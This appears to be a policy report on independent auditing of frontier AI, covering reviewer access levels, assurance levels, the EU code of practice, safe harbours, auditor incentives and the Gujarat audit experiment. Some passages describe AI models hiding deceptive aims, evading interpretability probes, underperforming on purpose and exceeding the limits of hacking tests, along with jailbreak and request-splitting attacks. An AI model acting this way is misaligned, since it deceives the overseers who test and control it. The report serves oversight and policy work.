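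Seth and Sankarapu concede that behavioural tests are sufficient for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or that a model has a particular ability. Such claims cover much of what regulators need. Utah can measure how often an AI renews a prescription it should have referred to a doctor, and a tester can measure how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer about suicide. These measurements don't require a theory of the model's aims, though the tests must be realistic.

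To test for hidden aims, Seth and Sankarapu want evidence from inside the model. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for patterns in a model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at those rates, false alarms would far outnumber correct flags if deception were rare. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 95% of deceptive responses would find 95 in a million responses and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones.

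They also cite a blind exercise in which teams with tools for inspecting a model did better at finding its hidden objective than a team denied access to data. Because the teams also differed in access to data, the exercise doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

Sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a model's internal activity into understandable features, have performed worse than simple probes in some studies and no better than random baselines in another. A developer could also train a model to satisfy a probe without changing the behaviour that matters. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods can't yet close the gap. They propose a voluntary trial in which outside reviewers repeat three kinds of internal test against thresholds fixed in advance and publish the result even if it is a failure. Some of these tests are feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but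 running the full set on the largest models in secure computing environments isn't yet practical.

If the trial fails, they recommend that governments ask developers to prove narrower claims. One alternative is a claim about control, meaning that a system's barriers would limit the damage even if the model had harmful aims. Such claims can also be wrong, as OpenAI's "highly isolated" test environment shows, but testers can attack a barrier directly without first finding out what the model is trying to do.

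## What outside reviewers need to see

The conclusions outside reviewers can support depend on what the company lets them see and for how long. Testers can attack a safeguard directly only if the company gives them a way to reach it. Testing a model can't settle safety claims about the company's own conduct, such as whether it ran the tests it promised or whether managers overruled its safety staff.

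### Kinds of access

Evaluators usually describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, reviewers send requests and read the replies. Grey-box access adds part of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, and allows reviewers to retrain it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats information about the model and time to test it as separate matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds company records and interviews with staff.

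| What reviewers get | What they can establish | Main risk to the company |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How it treats ordinary users and known attacks | Bad publicity |
| A special interface with safeguards removed | What the model could do if someone defeated the safeguards | A tester misuses the model or loses control of it |
| Model internals | Whether the model is hiding abilities, and how it stands up to stronger attacks | Theft of the weights or the design |
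| Training data and records | Whether test questions leaked into training, and whether there are undisclosed models | Loss of trade secrets and private data |
| Company documents | Whether the company ran its tests and followed its own rules | Leaks of security plans |
| Staff interviews | How people make decisions in practice | Know-how reaches rivals that use the same reviewer |

Tests of the public product are a poor guide to what a model could do, because filters can hide dangerous abilities and usage limits can keep testers from collecting enough results. Such tests also come too late to stop a bad release. Giving reviewers an interface with the safeguards off before launch avoids these problems and lets them compare the model with and without safeguards, as FAR.AI's researchers recommended.

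Seeing inside the model can also greatly reduce the testing needed. If a model would answer "yes" to a dangerous question one time in 10,000, reviewers who only read replies would need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a "yes" at least once. With access to the model's probabilities, they could get that rate from a single run. This works best for short answers, because a long answer can be worded in countless ways.

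Deeper access carries risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can use a model's output probabilities to work out its size and parts of its design. A version without safeguards can also do damage the tester didn't intend. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended limits of hacking tests at two outside testing partners, and said that some of these tests deliberately lower safeguards.

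Companies already let financial auditors and potential buyers read confidential material under strict terms, and AI companies could use the same methods. Reviewers could work on monitored laptops or in a reading room at the company, with each seeing only part of the material. A secure enclave, a sealed-off area of computer hardware, could let reviewers test a model without being able to copy it and without the company seeing their questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems outside commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues.

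### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. Their cost figures are loose estimates, and their dates are forecasts made in January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | What reviewers examine | What they take on trust | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
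| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | One system, through a black-box interface with filters on and off, plus a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company tells them | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Key systems with grey-box access, safety cases, samples of logs and training data, decision records, staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
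| 3. High | Several years, several million dollars a year | Every model with white-box access, and any decision or process, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, the computer hardware itself, and sites inspected at short notice by several separate teams | That nobody has a wholly new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

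Levels one and two can catch mistakes and carelessness, but only levels three and four are meant to catch a company that is lying. Level four should satisfy even a rival government. The dates for levels three and four assume that heavy investment begins soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend level one as a minimum for all frontier AI and level two as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

They want auditors to examine a whole company because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the others. A company may protect its main chatbot well but run a riskier model internally, or secure its public interface but leave its model weights exposed to theft.

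Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level because the closest collaborations they knew of went no further. In those collaborations, outsiders tested models through an interface, including versions trained not to refuse. They also saw some written reasoning and a few internal documents, interviewed one staff member and received private assurances from the company. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level, which most outside testing does not reach.

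METR's later investigation of Anthropic's hacking incidents went deeper in one respect, because employees could share confidential information, but it covered only those incidents, not the whole company.

The levels are a first sketch, and many of the people who proposed them work for organisations that test or audit AI and would gain from more auditing. The vocabulary isn't settled either. Charnock and colleagues say black-box testers may see a model's written reasoning, while Brundage and colleagues list it under grey-box access in one place and make it available at level one in another. An official who reads that reviewers had "grey-box access" should ask for a list of what the reviewers saw.

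### One claim at four levels

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. A company like these might tell a legislator that its safeguards prevent its models from helping anyone create such a weapon.

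At level one, specialists might spend three weeks making 3,000 varied attempts to get dangerous help from the finished product, without success. They might also test a version without filters and find that it has enough knowledge to be dangerous, which shows that the safeguards matter. Under the usual assumptions, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate per attempt. The reviewers could honestly write, "In three weeks, we found no way to get useful help from this version with these filters."

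Reviewers also need to know how many tries each attacker had. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time with prompt injection, in which a crafted input gets round a model's safeguards. If the tries were independent, each had only about a 7% chance of success. A test that allowed one try per attacker would have made the same safeguards look far stronger.

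At level two, the reviewers have months. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests, confirm that customers get the same model and filters the reviewers examined, and look for signs that the model underperformed on purpose. They try splitting a dangerous project into harmless-looking requests sent from several accounts. They also ask staff which people can switch the filters off. They could then write that the safeguards worked as described in the products they sampled and that the company reported its test results accurately, but not that every product has the safeguards.

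At level three, reviewers could check every version they know of, including internal models and any made for a single customer, and watch for changes. They would also examine how well the company protects its weights, because a thief could run the model without any filters. They might conclude that every known version either has the safeguards or is available only to named people. That conclusion would still depend on the company not having tampered with the monitoring.

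At level four, hardware checks and surprise inspections would let reviewers also say that they would probably have found an unprotected version even if the company had tried to hide one.

Reviewers could not say at any level that nobody will ever get past the safeguards. The higher levels mostly add confidence that the company has told the truth and shown everything, but a new jailbreak could defeat even an honest company's filters the next day. Three weeks of attacks by excellent biologists might therefore test the claim about safeguards better than a year of reading meeting minutes.

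### How outside testing works now

Outside evaluators often have very little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The institute's test of Claude Fable 5 lasted about two days. Evaluators rarely get a model more than a few weeks before launch, and they can lose part of that time to faulty interfaces and strict limits on requests. Sometimes the company updates the model halfway through testing, which invalidates the earlier results.

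Most outside evaluators have the same access as any customer. The American and British government institutes, METR and Apollo have had more access. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, it considered what OpenAI had told it privately about the models the company expected to build next. But companies often refuse to promise that they won't train on an evaluator's questions, according to Brundage and colleagues. If they do, a later model may pass because it was trained on the questions.

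Access also depends on geopolitics. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), who is at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complains that access to models such as Anthropic's Mythos follows political alliances more closely than safety records. Dong doesn't compare safety records, so that part of the complaint is unproven. But China is not among the ten members of the main network of government testing bodies, as listed in the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026).

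Confidential contracts usually determine what evaluators may publish, and outsiders seldom see the terms, though OpenAI has released excerpts from its pre-launch testing agreements. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, so readers can't judge their skill or ask them whether the company's summary is fair.

Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much openness as possible, with enough detail for others to repeat the work where feasible, but it would withhold biological and hacking test sets and the details of jailbreaks, according to a summary by UK AISI. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that evaluators increasingly need to disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they tried to bring out its abilities,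 what resources they had and how they checked the results. These disclosures would give an attacker little help, and they would let readers see how much work went into a test that found no problems.

There is some evidence that outside testing changes products. Brundage and colleagues write that the American and British institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. OpenAI credits the two institutes' work, including on safeguards against biological misuse, with "concrete improvements in our systems". Readers can't tell from that phrase what was wrong or whether the repair worked, but a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product.

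The clearest case from 2026 is Fable 5, because government testers, backed by an export order, reportedly demanded stronger safeguards before its return. Apollo had no such power over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released even though Apollo's tests were inconclusive.

Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, use outside assessments to confirm their own findings, add an independent method or bring in missing expertise. They do this only "where appropriate", and in practice each company decides when that is.

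### Testing without permission

Researchers who have no agreement with a company can test its products, as the groups that tested ChatGPT on suicide and self-harm did. But a researcher who asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent is hard to tell from an attacker. Terms of service often forbid such requests, so the company may close the researcher's account. It may also sue for breach of contract or, in some circumstances, under laws against hacking. Fear of these consequences can stop people from testing or from publishing what they find. Even invited auditors risk being sued if the company's share price falls after a critical report.

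A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a company's terms, not to punish research that meets stated conditions. Software companies often make such promises to people who report security flaws. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI researchers should qualify if they:

- test in good faith under published rules
- report flaws responsibly
- don't steal or misuse sensitive information
- break no other law

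The protection should cover account closures as well as lawsuits, since losing access can end a project even if no one sues. Companies could offer it without waiting for legislation.

Attackers could claim to be researchers. The conditions address most of this risk, because someone who sells a jailbreak or uses it to do harm would not qualify. A harder problem is that a court or company might decide only afterwards whether a researcher met the conditions, so cautious researchers may still not take the risk. Registering researchers in advance would give them more certainty, but if the company ran the register, it could turn away its critics.

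### What the EU code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has some of the most detailed rules on outside evaluation. Thirteen independent experts drafted it as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Its safety chapter (European Commission, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025) requires companies that sign to test their most advanced models and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them too. The risks they must assess include weapons of mass destruction, large-scale hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

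Evaluators must get adequate access, information and time. Where appropriate, their access must include the model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code gives 20 working days as suitable for most evaluations, at least four times as long as Apollo and the UK institute had to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies must not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission.

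One of two exceptions lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model must score no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of dangerous ability, apart from trivial differences, and the company must know of nothing else that materially raises the risk. This spares evaluators from examining every minor model. But a model that was on sale before the code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference unless there are reasonable grounds to doubt its safety, so outsiders may never have tested either model.

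The other exception applies when a company searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With so few evaluators available, an exception like this is probably necessary. It could also reward a company for offering terms that no good evaluator would accept, though the company has to justify to the EU's AI Office why it has no evaluator.

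The word "appropriate" gives companies more discretion. The code defines it as anything from accepted best practice to methods beyond the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues match this range to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. They suggest black-box access for minor updates and low-risk models, grey-box for large jumps in ability, and white-box when the decision to release depends on the result. A company that wanted to give reviewers less access could argue that black-box access is still best practice.

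The code also includes a limited safe harbour. After release, companies must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. They may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators follow rules much like those Brundage and colleagues propose. A company can delay publication by at most 30 working days, unless publishing would be unusually dangerous. The protection appears to cover only evaluators the company has selected under its published criteria, so it may not help a researcher with an ordinary account.

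### When a finding expires

A reviewer's conclusion applies to the system as it was during the review. Afterwards the company may retrain the model, connect it to new tools, give it a memory of past conversations or loosen a filter. Companies sometimes make changes without telling customers, such as switching to a cheaper, weaker version when demand is high. Any of these changes could make the reviewer's conclusion wrong within days.

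A finding can also go out of date when the product stays the same. If someone discovers a new kind of jailbreak, a clean test from last month is no longer much evidence that the model can resist today's attackers. The EU code covers both cases. Companies must update their risk report for a model if its abilities or uses change materially, if a serious incident occurs, or if better evaluation methods cast doubt on the old results. If a company's deliberate change to the model requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before the changed model goes on sale. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

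Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and that it lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes. Once or twice a year, auditors would review things that change slowly, such as who can approve a release. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would monitor everything that changes from day to day.

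The automatic part could send the product a steady stream of test requests and compare the replies with earlier ones. If 1,000 requests a day normally produced five harmful replies, a day with 20 would be a clear sign that something had changed. Rare failures would take much longer to notice. If the rate rose from one in 100,000 to five in 100,000, testers would need about 100 days to see five failures where they expected one. The company could also learn to recognise the requests, so the testers would have to keep changing them and send them from ordinary accounts.

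Outsiders can't detect a change in a company's internal model by watching replies, because they never use that model. Auditors would need the company's own records to detect it. Dong suggests keeping records that nobody can alter unnoticed, showing which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptographic proofs would let outsiders check this without seeing the model's weights. These measures would establish that the company is still running the model an auditor approved, but not that the auditor was right to approve it.

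It's also unclear how much a product should have to change before a finding about it no longer applies. Auditors would never finish if every adjustment counted, and companies would have a reason to delay useful repairs. But if only new models counted, a company could gradually change a product's behaviour without ever triggering a review. The EU's test of whether a model is "similarly safe" is one attempt to set a threshold, but it relies on quick benchmarks, which can miss the changes that matter.

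## Who chooses, pays and checks the reviewers

An auditor with full access to a company's models and records may still hesitate to publish a finding if doing so would mean losing the client. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* overstates the problem when it says that safety claims for AI rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they have selected, since government institutes also test models and some researchers do so without permission. But the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 follow the usual pattern, in which the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

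### Why a paid reviewer may go easy

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the report can be biased without any bribery. If the company can hire someone else next year, a reputation for leniency brings an auditor more work. Some psychologists argue that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try. The company and the auditor can also agree on a scope so narrow that the auditor never examines the main danger, even though every sentence in the report is true.

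Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many AI assessors are small, which makes them more dependent on each client. An evaluator that gets all its income in equal shares from three frontier developers would lose a third of it if one of them left.

Reviewers also have a conflict of interest when they helped build what they review. The Frontier Model Forum says that when developers bring in outsiders for expertise they lack, those outsiders may design the tests themselves. A firm that designed a company's biological tests, for example, is badly placed to judge them later.

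The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 calls for external auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The objection is sound, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules on who qualifies.

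### Other ways to choose and pay

Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor are separate decisions, and a government could take either or both away from the company.

| Arrangement | What it improves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns auditors at random | Auditors can't win work by being lenient | Needs several teams qualified for the same job |
| Developers pay into a common fund, which pays the auditors | No single client controls an auditor's income | Auditors still depend on the industry as a whole |
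| The government pays | Auditors don't depend on the industry | Officials can apply pressure or cut the budget |
| Insurers pay | The payer loses money if a report is too lenient | Insurers care only about losses they cover |

Some evidence from finance suggests that who pays for a review can affect its result. One study compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

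Insurers have a good reason to want accurate audits, because they pay when something goes wrong. But if a policy covers $500 million and a disaster costs $5 billion, the insurer bears only a tenth of the loss. A liability shield like the one proposed in Illinois would weaken that incentive further, because insurers would have fewer claims to pay. Some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

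Public money avoids these limits. The European think tank interface has urged the EU's AI Office and member states to support assessors through competitions and grants. Government funding creates its own conflict of interest, as in the Fable 5 dispute, when one part of the Commerce Department tested a model that another part had restricted. A fund independent of both ministers and companies would reduce that conflict. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar body, a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and fund their work.

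### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these arrangements comes from environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator.

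The system's safeguards required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At the average price, some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

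Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. By lot, 233 plants moved to a new system and 240 stayed under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
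- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

In 29% of audits under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

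About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Comparing each firm's reports under the two systems gave similar results. The same firms reported more truthfully when the incentives changed, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

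Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed, and a legislature that copied only one part would be relying on theory. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because higher pay without rechecks leaves room for side payments, and rechecks without random assignment leave auditors with a reason to please the plants that might rehire them.

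### What carries over to AI

A simple model shows which parts would be easiest to copy. An auditor who cared only about money would report honestly when:

q × d × L > G

Here q is the chance that someone rechecks the report, d the chance that a recheck exposes a false report, L the auditor's loss if exposed, and G the gain from leniency. Suppose leniency is worth $1 million in repeat business and a supervisor rechecks 20% of reports. If rechecks expose nine in ten false reports, the auditor must stand to lose at least $5.6 million. If they expose only three in ten, that minimum rises to $16.7 million.

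Random assignment and a common fund would carry over best to AI, because they work by lowering G and so need no agreed way to measure safety. Rechecks and accuracy pay depend on d, which was high in Gujarat because a second team could sample the same pollutant at the same outlet, typically within ten days, and compare the result with a numerical limit. Most AI safety claims have no comparable measurement. If one team breaks a model's safeguards and another doesn't, the second team may have been careless or just less inventive.

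Supervisors could still raise d for parts of an audit by rerunning a sample of the auditor's prompts on the same version of the model, or by comparing the report with the company's records. They could also plant a fault, such as a hidden ability in a test model, and see whether the auditor finds it. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical scheme, in which a supervisor secretly changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it.

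The small size of the market is a harder problem. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of broadly similar plants, whereas frontier AI has only a few developers and few teams able to examine them closely. A random draw might assign hacking specialists to judge biological safeguards. The regulator could draw only from teams qualified for each type of risk, but for some risks there may be just one or two. A trial like Gujarat's would be more practical among the many businesses that use AI for hiring or customer service.

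Honest reporting also reduced pollution because the regulator acted on bad results. If nothing happens to an AI developer after an audit finds problems, more truthful reporting may not change the developer's behaviour.

### New York City's hiring audits

A law can also fail before an auditor does any work. New York City passed a law in 2021, enforced from July 2023, that requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited every year for race and sex bias and to publish the results. Auditors compare the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups:

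impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the selection rate for women is 0.75 times the rate for men. American employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports on a search by 155 student investigators for audits from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers and only 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants.

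The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools. The law also gives employers wide discretion to decide whether a tool is covered, because it applies only when the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. If an employer concluded that its recruiters still make the decisions, it could publish no audit, and an outsider could not tell whether it had broken the law. Almost all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

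The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* treats the law as a warning, describing it as apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Frontier AI laws partly avoid this problem because their revenue and computing-power thresholds leave companies less room to exempt themselves. A public list of covered companies would let anyone see which ones had failed to publish an audit.

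### Supervising the auditors

Accountants faced similar conflicts of interest long before AI evaluators did. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that accounting firms stake their reputations on every report. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The collapse shows how heavy the penalty can be, but the risk of it did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts.

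Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act put the auditors of public companies under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that decides who may audit such companies and can investigate and fine auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. The act and later rules also restricted the other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

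These reforms left companies paying their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it. Gujarat's experience suggests that such a rule would not have been enough by itself, since the state already had a three-year limit when its auditors were filing false reports.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The body would be private so that it could keep up with the technology, but the government would have final approval over its standards. It could punish bad auditors by revoking their accreditation. It would supervise auditors rather than test models itself, unlike the industry standards body that AI companies have discussed.

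They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard contract terms and observe a waiting period before moving between audit firms and AI companies. The waiting period would discourage auditors from going easy on a future employer. It would also make auditors harder to recruit, because many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

A PCAOB inspector can compare an auditor's work with detailed accounting standards. A supervisor of AI auditors would have to start with simpler questions, such as whether the auditor ran the tests it reported, had the necessary expertise and kept enough evidence for someone else to check. These questions would catch careless and dishonest auditors, but not careful, honest ones who used a poor method. Planting known faults in a system and checking whether auditors find them could help identify that last group.

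### First steps in California and Virginia

Three state laws from 2026 start to build this kind of supervision, but none creates a full equivalent of the PCAOB. Governor Newsom signed the two California laws on 9 September.

| Law | What it does | What it leaves for later |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Has a state agency convene working groups on standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", which would assess AI systems | The standards themselves |
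| California AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from offering or conducting audits | An agreed way to judge whether an audit is technically good |
| Virginia HB 797 | Has a legislative commission study licences for AI auditors and recommend a bill | Whether to license auditors at all |

The laws, as the Transparency Coalition describes them, leave developers to choose and pay their auditors. The register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A March draft prohibited conflicts of interest and created a channel for reporting misconduct (AGORA's *California AB 1405*). Gujarat also certified its auditors and threatened to strike off dishonest ones, so the register's value will depend on whether California checks its auditors' work.

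An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for complying with the law and a stricter one for safety, according to the California Assembly. The commission would also have written procedures for suspending auditors. If the summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* is right, the first version would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over certified models. That protection would have made a certificate much more valuable to developers and a lenient certifier more attractive.

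The bill came from Fathom, a nonprofit, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* promotes a market in which governments set safety outcomes and license private verifiers to compete. Competition may lead to better tests, but if developers choose the verifier, it also rewards low prices and easy passes. Gujarat's auditors competed so hard on price that an audit cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include.

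California is also considering closer supervision of developers. Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether evaluators should work inside the most advanced AI companies and what should count as an adequate audit (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. Evaluators who work inside one company for years may come to share its outlook, so they would need to rotate even if the state paid them.

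### Objections to audit requirements

Business groups argue that these laws come too early. A witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there are no objective standards for judging AI auditors, according to Citizen Portal. The witness predicted that a register without standards would produce uneven audits and "breed distrust". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) also describes AI assurance, its term for this kind of checking, as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The objection is strong against a register alone but weaker against the two Californian laws together, because SB 813 starts the work on standards. Auditors also have little reason to train staff before anyone has to buy audits.

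The ban on unregistered auditors could make the shortage worse, and a broad definition of "audit" could silence critics who test chatbots without permission. An early version of AB 1405 set standards for audits done under state statutes, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Limiting the ban to those audits would protect unpaid researchers and still stop unqualified firms from selling legally required audits.

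The burden of paying for an audit depends mostly on a company's size. The cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs $300,000 to $600,000, which is at most 0.12% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, but 6% to 12% for one with $5 million. Desai warns that smaller firms may be unable to take part, which would leave gaps in the market. In frontier laws, revenue thresholds like the one in Illinois largely resolve this concern. For a small company that offers a high-risk product, such as a therapy chatbot for teenagers, a narrower audit or a subsidy from the common fund would be safer than an exemption.

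Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Once companies know which tests an auditor will run, they can train their models to pass those tests without making them safer. Auditors can keep their questions secret, but a simulation suggests that secrecy has mixed effects. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) modelled an AI market with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, news media, funders and 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds. Compared with making benchmark contents public, keeping them private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

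Dave and colleagues chose the rules and weights that the simulated companies followed, and language models made some of the strategic decisions. They therefore offer the results as hypotheses, not predictions. They did not test who should pay auditors. The simulation gives auditors a reason to check whether secret questions still measure what users need, but legislators can't use it to predict how real companies would respond.

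False reassurance is perhaps the most serious objection, because an audit that misses most problems can still produce an official-looking pass. Suppose a share f of companies have a serious flaw, an audit catches a share c of those flaws, and it never fails a sound company. The chance that a company with a pass still has a flaw is:

f(1 − c) ÷ [f(1 − c) + (1 − f)]

If 10% of companies have a flaw and audits catch 30% of them, a company that passes still has a 7.2% chance of having the flaw. If audits catch 90%, that chance falls to 1.1%. Even the weaker audit is better than nothing, provided nobody relaxes other safeguards because of it. A legislature that grants a liability shield in return for a pass needs to know how often the audit catches flaws, and nobody has yet measured that rate for AI audits.

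The last objection is capture, in which the people a system is supposed to control come to run it. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than the public. Auditors gain from laws that require more audits, and established firms gain from rules that keep out newcomers. Supporters can reply that letting developers test themselves gives the companies even more control. That is a good argument for outside review, but it doesn't settle who should write the rules. Developers and would-be auditors both have knowledge that SB 813's working groups need, so excluding them would be a mistake. The state could still reserve seats for people with no financial stake, publish each member's ties to the industry and make the final decision itself.
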